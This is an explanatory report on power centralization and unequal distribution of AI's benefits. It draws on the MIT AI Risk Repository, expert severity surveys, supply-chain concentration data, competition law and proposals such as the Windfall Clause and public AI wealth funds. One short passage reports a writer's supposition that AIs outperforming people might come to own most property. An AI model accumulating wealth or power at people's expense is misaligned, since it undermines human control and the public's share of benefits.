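# Power centralization and unfair distribution of AI's benefits: subdomain 6.1 of the MIT AI Risk Repository

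## What does subdomain 6.1 cover, and how serious do experts think it is?

Advanced AI is expensive to build, and its owners can decide what it does, who may use it and at what price. Many researchers therefore worry that it will move wealth and power towards a fairly small group: some technology companies, the countries where they are based, and perhaps a government that wants to watch and control its own citizens. The economic and political worries are hard to separate, because the wealthy can buy influence over governments and use it to protect their wealth.

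The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks that researchers, companies and governments have described in published work. One of its 24 subdomains, numbered 6.1, is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits".

### How the researchers built the repository

Most of the people behind the repository work at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or at the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository*, a paper by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) in the journal *Patterns*, explains that the team collected the many existing lists of AI risks because their terms were inconsistent, with the same word used for different dangers and different words for the same one. "Privacy" might refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government spying on people.

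In April 2024 the reviewers searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They excluded documents that weren't in English or that covered only one industry, place or type of risk. Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool ranked the records by likely relevance, so the reviewers could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Recommendations from experts and the public have since added another 31.

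The database has grown accordingly. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, said the first version (2024) held more than 700 risks from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, and the *Patterns* paper of March 2026 lists 1,725 from 74.

The team copied out each risk in its source's own words and then classified it in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm into seven broad domains, which split into the 24 subdomains. The team based each taxonomy on an existing published scheme and kept revising it until it fit the risks. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the others where necessary. The team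 has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way, which matters for 6.1 because its boundaries are not sharp.

### Where 6.1 ends and its neighbours begin

Slattery and colleagues define 6.1 as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those that own powerful AI systems or have access to them. In their definition, this concentration leads to an inequitable distribution of benefits and a more unequal society.

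Subdomain 6.2, on inequality and job quality, sounds almost the same as 6.1. When a company replaces its call centre with a chatbot, 6.2 covers the staff who lose their jobs or accept lower pay to keep them, while 6.1 covers the profits that now go to the chatbot's owner.

Subdomain 6.4, competitive dynamics, covers the race between AI developers. Skipping safety tests to release a model before a rival is a 6.4 problem, even if the developer later goes bankrupt. It becomes a 6.1 problem if the developer wins and can keep everyone else out.

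Subdomain 6.1 overlaps most with 4.1, which covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Subdomain 4.1 is about what people do with AI, such as a ministry using it to censor critics automatically, while 6.1 is about the position of whoever controls the AI. But the longer description of 6.1 in the paper's supplement also includes censorship, oppression and surveillance by those who control centralised AI, and it ends with a totalitarian regime that may be extremely hard to dismantle. The coders had to put each risk in the one subdomain that fitted best, so they could plausibly have put an AI-enabled coup in either.

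### What the source documents say

Slattery and colleagues put 4% of the 1,506 risks they sorted by domain under 6.1, and these risks appear in 41% of the documents. They do not give a count, but 4% is about 60 risks, or between 53 and 67 allowing for rounding. PromptRiskDB, a third-party website that republishes the database, lists only 46, from 26 documents. That is probably an undercount, because the paper's own table marks 29 documents. The three that PromptRiskDB lacks are a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz and papers by Wirtz and colleagues (2022) and Gipiškis and colleagues (2024).

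The 29 documents are also not all independent. Three are successive papers by Laura Weidinger and various colleagues, and two are the interim and full versions of the same international report on AI safety.

Clarke and Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) explains how AI could lead to monopoly, in a passage that PromptRiskDB reproduces under *Unequal distribution of harms and benefits*. Companies with more data, computing power and talent can build better products. These products win them a larger share of the market, which pays for more of all three. If nothing interrupts this loop, it tends towards monopoly. The argument is plausible, but we would need to measure the AI market to know whether it has in fact gone that way. In another passage on PromptRiskDB, Clarke and Whittlestone see many ways in which AI could concentrate power, but note that there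 was little analysis of where these would lead in the long run.

The loop runs on a few things that have their own names in the field:

- *Compute* is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres.
- *Hyperscalers* are the largest owners of those data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle.
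- A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time. OpenAI is one. Google is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler.
- An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may download. Running it still takes enough compute, so free parameters do little for somebody who has no access to the chips.

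Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023) focuses more on who loses out. According to the extract on PromptRiskDB, inequality can arise between individuals, between countries, and between the developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build applications on them. The last of these is easy to overlook because a successful AI company can still depend on a supplier that sets the prices it pays and could decide to compete with it.

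Solaiman and colleagues address political power in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). The paper's PromptRiskDB entry, headed "Concentration of Authority", describes generative AI as a means of adding to authoritative power and reinforcing dominant values, sometimes deliberately and sometimes less directly. Gabriel and colleagues' *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accounts for six of the 46 entries in the copy and is one of the main sources for the supplement's description of 6.1. Slattery and colleagues draw on it to warn that once welfare offices, tax filing, insurance and hospitals rely on AI, people who cannot use the systems properly, many of whom are already badly off, may lose access to things they need.

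The causal coding reflects the differences between these complaints. The source documents attribute 69% of the 6.1 risks to human decisions and only 6% to the decisions of an AI system. They describe the concentration as deliberate in 35% of the risks and as a side effect in 33%, and leave the intent unclear in 31%.

The repository records how often people write about a risk. It doesn't measure how likely or severe the risk is, and frequency can be a poor guide to either. For example, competitive dynamics appears in only 21% of the documents and makes up about 1% of the risks, but it tied for first when experts rated all 24 subdomains for severity.

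### How experts rate it

Those ratings come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

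For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), looking ahead to September 2030. They did this twice. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that governments and organisations take no further AI-specific measures, and the other assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective ones. These are the four risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

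| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization (6.1) | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Subdomain 6.1 ranks fourth out of 24, but it is effectively tied for first because the gap is only 0.02 on a five-point scale. The 95% interval around its average of 18.0% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. That interval shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of experts, not how close it is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of belief.

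In the last column, mitigations cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by more than half but took only about seven points off power centralization, which stayed above 10%. One panellist's explanation was that pragmatic measures target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust law moves slowly. Another pointed out that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. Both reasons make sense, but "pragmatic mitigations" was deliberately vague in the survey, and some experts may have pictured much tougher policies than others did.

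The panel also rated how vulnerable different groups are, and agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. It rated the companies that supply compute and data as the least vulnerable group for most of the 24 risks, which is roughly what one would expect if power collects around the infrastructure.

The 18% should be read with caution. It comes from far fewer than 272 people, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, and 80 claimed expertise in 6.1. People who choose to study a danger also tend to think it serious. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good track record did. As a partial check, all the experts, whatever their field, could name the three risks that concerned them most. Of the whole panel, 23.5% picked power centralization, second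 only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. So the concern extends beyond the specialists, although everyone on the panel works on AI risk in some way.

The study is not independent of the repository either. All five people who ran it also co-wrote the repository paper, and many of the panellists co-wrote the study. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. None of this is a reason to suspect the numbers, but the overlap means that nobody was testing the categories. The experts had to give a single rating to "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so they could not show that they were very worried about power centralization but unconcerned about how benefits are distributed.

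The biggest difficulty is the study's definition of "catastrophic". An expert could choose this level because of more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge are not equally bad. At least one panellist seems to have had the wrong financial threshold in mind, since a comment on fraud puts it at $20 billion. An authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic, unless the collapse is global or the regime cannot be removed. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship by 2030, and it leaves out some takeovers that most people would call a catastrophe.

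In their written comments, the experts pictured 6.1 very differently. One described large companies driving AI start-ups out of business, with heavy losses for their investors. Another noted that the ten largest companies, by now mostly AI companies, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. A third expected AI wealth to flow into property and raise housing costs. A fourth worried that countries in the global south without AI infrastructure would react more slowly to everything.

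## Who controls AI's inputs and models, and what could loosen that control?

If better products really do pay for more data, compute and talent, as Clarke and Whittlestone argue, the effect should appear in market shares. Economists often summarise these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They express each firm's share of a market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

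HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Squaring the market shares makes large firms count for much more than small ones. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 8,100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000), while ten rivals with 1% each add 10 between them. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

### Concentration along the supply chain

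The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the steps of AI production on this scale, with figures as of July 2026. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the index, the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
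| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. TSMC of Taiwan does almost all of the packaging, which joins memory and logic into a working chip. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips themselves, but one firm supplies about 86% of them, so the index would be at least about 7,400.

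Most public argument is about the companies that develop models, but model development is the least concentrated step on these figures. Its figure of 1,150 is also the least reliable in the table, because it comes from one platform, OpenRouter, which lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through a single connection. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their requests more widely than ChatGPT subscribers do. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, but their share of AI use worldwide is probably much lower.

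Grouping the developers by country gives a very different result. Akimitsu's index for the countries that produce frontier models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. In 2025, a full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, so the index works out to a little over 4,000, more than twice the US threshold.

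This complicates Akimitsu's main finding, that concentration rises from models back towards raw materials. The index measures concentration by firm for models and chips, but by country for minerals. Measured by country, frontier models score about the same as cobalt mining (5,562). The contrast between models and chipmaking still holds, because both figures are by firm.

The danger with gallium is that the supply stops. China began to require export licences for it in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. A high score need not mean high prices, because gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would barely change the total.

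### Who owns the compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Google alone owned about 25%, or some five million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself. All Chinese customers together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

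Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used under half of this compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mainly from hyperscalers. Their combined share is growing. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that anyone could keep paying for such growth, since the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres.

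The five hyperscalers and China hold more than three quarters of the world's AI compute. Smaller American companies own some of the remainder, and Europe, India, Japan, Africa and Latin America share the rest. Businesses in those regions can rent compute, which works well for most purposes, but the provider sets the terms and must follow US rules on whom it may serve. When capacity is short, these businesses also bid against OpenAI and Anthropic. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from those two companies is the most likely reason.

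Having data centres or minerals on its territory does not free a country from this dependence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes conflicts over water around data centres in Santiago, Chile, where residents bear the local burdens but have little influence on the decisions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt, but China refines 79% of it.

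The hyperscalers also invest in the developers that rent from them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and that Amazon and Google's parent company both hold stakes in Anthropic. In a staff report, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) warned that these partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and make it costly for the partner developers to change cloud provider.

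Universities have largely stopped building the most capable models. According to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Academics still do plenty of other AI research, but Marciniak points out that they may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems without industrial-scale compute.

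### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

Korinek and Vipra give two main reasons to expect more concentration. The first is economies of scale. Training a model is expensive but each answer is cheap, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales. The second is economies of scope. One model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so its owner can enter many markets without training a new one. The cost of entry has also climbed, with spending on compute for frontier systems growing about threefold a year over some fifteen years. But Korinek and Vipra did not claim that a monopoly already existed. By November 2024, sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all competitors a year before, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs.

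Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that high fixed costs alone do not create a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two firms could by splitting it, or C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ + Q₂ = Q. The size of the fixed cost therefore matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for answering users' requests and more than $13 billion in revenue.

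They also think latecomers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and in late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. No railway could have kept its monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

The cost comparison is weaker than it looks, because a final training run is only part of what a developer must spend before it has anything to sell. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute bill, which included some research, at $16 billion. That is more than the revenue Goldstein and Salib give for that year. They acknowledge that DeepSeek's $5 million also leaves out research, but respond that others can now build on the results, which is true as long as developers publish them.

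Some customers pay more for the newest models instead of using older, cheaper ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when anyone could download models that were only months behind the best. But Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its growth is also evidence that a newcomer can still become a leading AI company.

The largest company could also benefit from having the most user data. Goldstein and Salib believe this advantage has weakened because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on millions of users.

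*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) contains a mathematical model that supports the opposite conclusion. In the model, the market tips towards a single firm when η/μ_D, roughly the strength of the data feedback divided by the speed at which old data loses its value, exceeds a critical level. Human feedback and synthetic data supposedly push the industry past that level. But developers make synthetic data with compute, so it is not clear why that data should favour the firm with the most users. The model shows that tipping is possible, but somebody would have to measure the ratio to show that it is happening.

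Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power may help, because the prospect of profit gives companies a reason to invest in innovation. They advise doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. Their argument depends on the profits being temporary, which requires competitors to stay close behind the leader.

Their argument covers only models. They accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and make no prediction about them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, and like-minded scholars object to treating these layers separately. In a 2023 report for AI Now, Jai Vipra (Korinek's co-author) and Sarah Myers West described the supply chain for compute as monopolised at key points. Marciniak adds that one company may own the cloud, build the model, put it into office software and collect data on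 how people use it. A user who switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude changes developer, but Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it chips.

Market shares may not reflect such ties at all. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce for the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of the generative AI market and Microsoft had 30%. Counted as rivals, they contribute 2,421 to the HHI. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and if the two were counted as a single supplier, they would contribute 4,761.

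Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj reach a similar view in *Old Moats for New Models*, drawing on the history of earlier technologies. They argue that rivals can often copy an invention but still need things the incumbents control, such as compute and private data. They expect most newcomers to build applications on top of the big companies' models, as app developers do on smartphones.

This explanation fits the ownership of compute better than it fits the market shares of models, but it is difficult to test, and Marciniak's review does not measure the effect. A company that expands across layers also sometimes increases competition. For example, Google's own chips compete with Nvidia's.

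### Competition law

The European Union is trying to regulate cloud computing. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Its reasons included high switching costs and the importance of AI tools in businesses' choice of cloud provider (TMTPost, *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*). The Commission thus considered how dependent customers are on these providers as well as how large the providers are, which is close to what AI Now's allies recommend.

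Gatekeeper status would allow the Commission to make Microsoft and Amazon unbundle their services and make them work with competitors' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. The companies would have six months to comply. The final decision still seemed to be pending on 4 December 2026, when Hale (2026) wrote in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way...* that they "could become" gatekeepers.

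Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating Microsoft's position in business software, and AI came up in the responses to its inquiry (Adshead, 2026, *The £1,100 lock-in*). By October Microsoft faced a possible "strategic market status" designation, which would let the regulator impose rules on its conduct (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance*).

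In the United States, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement that lets developers slow down for safety could also protect them from competitors, so reducing racing this way could increase concentration.

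Even if all these regulators succeeded, the most concentrated steps would stay just as concentrated. Akimitsu points out that a merger review cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or apply to a foreign state's refineries. ASML is in the EU, so the Commission could act if the company abused its position, but that would not create a competitor.

Governments therefore use subsidies and export controls. Subsidies could plausibly work for gallium. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, but recover almost none of the gallium, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Export controls may make concentration worse. Tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales to China, whose share of the world's compute has been falling.

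### Open-weight models

Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back, so it is a real alternative to renting access from a frontier developer. In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib estimated that such models were about six months behind the best closed ones.

Running a large open-weight model is still expensive. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes at least six chips, and serving a large number of people takes many more. A university could run one copy, but a government that wanted to offer the model to every citizen would probably have to rent from a hyperscaler.

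The supply of open models also depends on companies willing to give them away. Azoulay and colleagues hoped a "rogue" technology giant would do so to weaken its rivals, and had Meta in mind. But Meta later delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Many of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so countries that use them to stay independent of American companies rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing them.

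The main objection to open weights is misuse. Users can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. The AI Frontiers essay conceded all this in August 2025 but argued that restrictions need firmer evidence of harm, since even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage. Today's open-weight models are considerably stronger than the closed models of that time, so that claim needs checking again. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated weapons and cyberattacks about as severe as power centralization, so accepting more of one risk to reduce the other is not clearly worthwhile.

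### Public compute

Governments could also own some of the chips. Azoulay and colleagues favour shared access to the assets that newcomers lack, and list compute first. Existing public machines are far smaller than private fleets. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100. At the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 300 times as much compute, and Google owned about 900 times as much.

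Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run developer would achieve much, because private money is already plentiful and every company is competing for the same few experts. Their doubt is reasonable if the aim is to rival frontier models, since Isambard-AI is far too small for that. Marciniak, however, wants public compute so that universities can test companies' claims and look for risks without depending on the firms they are evaluating. That takes much less compute, although the researchers would still need access to the models.

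## Will AI's income go to a few owners, and how could it be shared?

Even if AI companies compete fiercely, most of the income from AI could go to a small part of the population, because few people own much of any company. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), report that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, while the poorer half of the country owns 1%. Most people live mainly on wages, so how widely income is spread depends heavily on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre.

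### Why more capital has usually raised wages

The essay by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, takes its title from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth becomes more concentrated unless wars or redistribution intervene. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, while workers become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Owners who accumulate capital therefore push their own returns down and wages up.

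This correction fails if machines can do everything workers do. Extra robots then stay useful without extra people to operate them, and the owners' share of income keeps growing.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies switch between workers and machines when their relative cost changes. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machines, and companies respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. In a standard model with a constant σ, where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour:

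capital income ÷ labour income ∝ (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives a third of all income, so the ratio on the left is 0.5, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05, which gives capital about 5% of income. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½. The ratio grows by √10, or about 3.16, to 1.58, and capital receives about 61%. The same model also shows what happens to output and wages:

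| σ | Capital share afterwards | Total output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

Wages rise in every row. Even when σ is 2 and the labour share drops from 67% to 39%, each worker earns about 70% more, because total income grows enough to outweigh the smaller share. Workers are in trouble only if machines become near-perfect substitutes for them. Employers would then pay a worker no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, and that cost could keep falling.

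So far, σ appears to be low. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They examine what would follow if AI changed that, but make no claim about when it will.

### How far could the capital share rise?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but not that the share will reach 100%. He argues that a 100% share would require either that humans have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital keeps growing forever. People invest only while the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30% a year and savers want another 3%, capital must earn at least 33% a year, however much of it already exists.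 Once the return drops below that, capital stops accumulating, perhaps when it receives 70% or 80% of income.

This is a good objection to the claim that "approximately everything" will belong to the richest investors and their heirs. It is less reassuring about inequality, since a capital share of 70% would be about twice the historical level. Albrecht also accepts that robots building robots would make capital cheaper to replace, which lowers the return investors need. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

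Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to keep paying for some work because a human does it. His article *AI and the Human Condition* points out that farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1% now, and that the people who left farming found new and better-paid work. Thompson expects workers to find such work again, with more demand for human art and company.

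Trammell and Patel reply that their argument requires only that buyers treat machine-made versions as reasonable substitutes, not that machines take every job. If people instead spend their savings from cheaper goods on human singers and carers, labour's share of income could rise. People found new work when machines took over farm tasks, but that history is weaker evidence about machines that could also learn the new work.

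Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, doubts that today's shareholders would keep their property. In *Dos Capital* (2026), he asks why AIs that outperform people at everything, including investing, would leave humans with nearly all the capital. AIs could end up with most property if they are allowed to own it, and even if they aren't, human owners would still depend on somebody to enforce their claims. This argument counts against the idea of a permanent class of rich heirs, but if shareholders did lose their property, everyone else could be worse off too.

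Mowshowitz also cares less about inequality itself than about great wealth turning into power. In a world of such abundance, a very small tax could keep everybody comfortable, and it would hardly matter that someone else owned a galaxy. But Mowshowitz worries that voters may lose the ability to impose even a small tax once nobody needs their work.

### The labour share so far

Official figures show that workers' share of US income has fallen. Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of gross domestic income in the national accounts, down from about 58% in 1970. The labour share is higher on another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share on this measure has recently reached 44%, leaving 56% for labour.

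None of this shows that AI is the cause. Much of the decline came between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, all of which could still be lowering the share.

AI may also be lowering labour's share of income without replacing workers. Nvidia's large profits on chips, for example, count as capital income. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, so labour's share of it falls when companies own more equipment that loses value quickly, even if the owners end up no richer. To attribute the fall to automation, researchers would need to show that the labour share fell further in businesses that adopted AI than in similar ones that did not.

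### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, agreed between countries because owners can move their investments abroad. They expect moving investments to become easier. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return.

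Albrecht thinks workers would bear the tax. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax on returns means that a machine must earn 10% before anyone will build it. Companies would then build fewer machines, and the workers who would have used them would earn less. An international agreement can stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. Albrecht adds that the conditions that would let capital grow explosively would also make it easy to withhold.

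The objection is strongest during a transition, while most people still live on wages. If labour ever earned almost nothing, workers would have little pay left to lose and would depend on whatever the tax raised. Albrecht's calculation also covers only wages, and the government could use the revenue to offset some of the loss. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today.

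In a note added in January 2026, they discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. In a simple model, this tax does not discourage saving. It would help people who own nothing to buy what they need, but ownership would still become more concentrated, so it addresses concerns about poverty better than concerns about the power that comes with wealth.

### The Windfall Clause

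Companies could also promise part of their profits in advance. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract that commits AI developers to donate some of any profits too large to explain without a transformative breakthrough. The trigger is a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their example has brackets like those of an income tax:

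| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Part of the slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose gross world product is $120 trillion, roughly today's level, and a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is about $251 billion, or just over 10% of its profit.

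The first threshold is no longer remote, since Google's parent company Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024. But the 1% bracket raises very little, and no company has come close to the 20% bracket. The idea might appeal to companies partly because signing costs almost nothing as long as enormous profits are unlikely, and it earns some goodwill.

The main doubt is whether the clause could be enforced. It matters only once a company is richer than most governments, and such a company may be very hard to hold to a contract. The company could develop its best model in an affiliate that never signed, or reinvest so heavily that it reports little profit, as fast-growing companies often do anyway.

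OpenAI's history is not encouraging. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, before the cap had cost investors anything. The non-profit received a stake of about 26% but lost its claim to all returns above the cap.

### Public shares in AI companies

A government that owns shares in a company doesn't have to rely on the company's promises. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. By July it had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. The plan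 followed the example of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

President Trump likes the general idea. In June he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner" of the AI companies, and Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) mentions stakes of 1% to 5%, which would be voluntary.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders published on 18 June would require AI companies with annual sales above $200 million to hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. Businesses such as Google would first have to separate their AI operations from the rest. Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block harmful decisions. The office estimates that paying out 5% of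 the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000 annually.

The two plans differ enormously in what people would receive. With 340 million US residents and a more cautious payout of 4% a year, the sums are:

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, valued at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |
| 5% of a $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $2 billion | $6 |
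| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |

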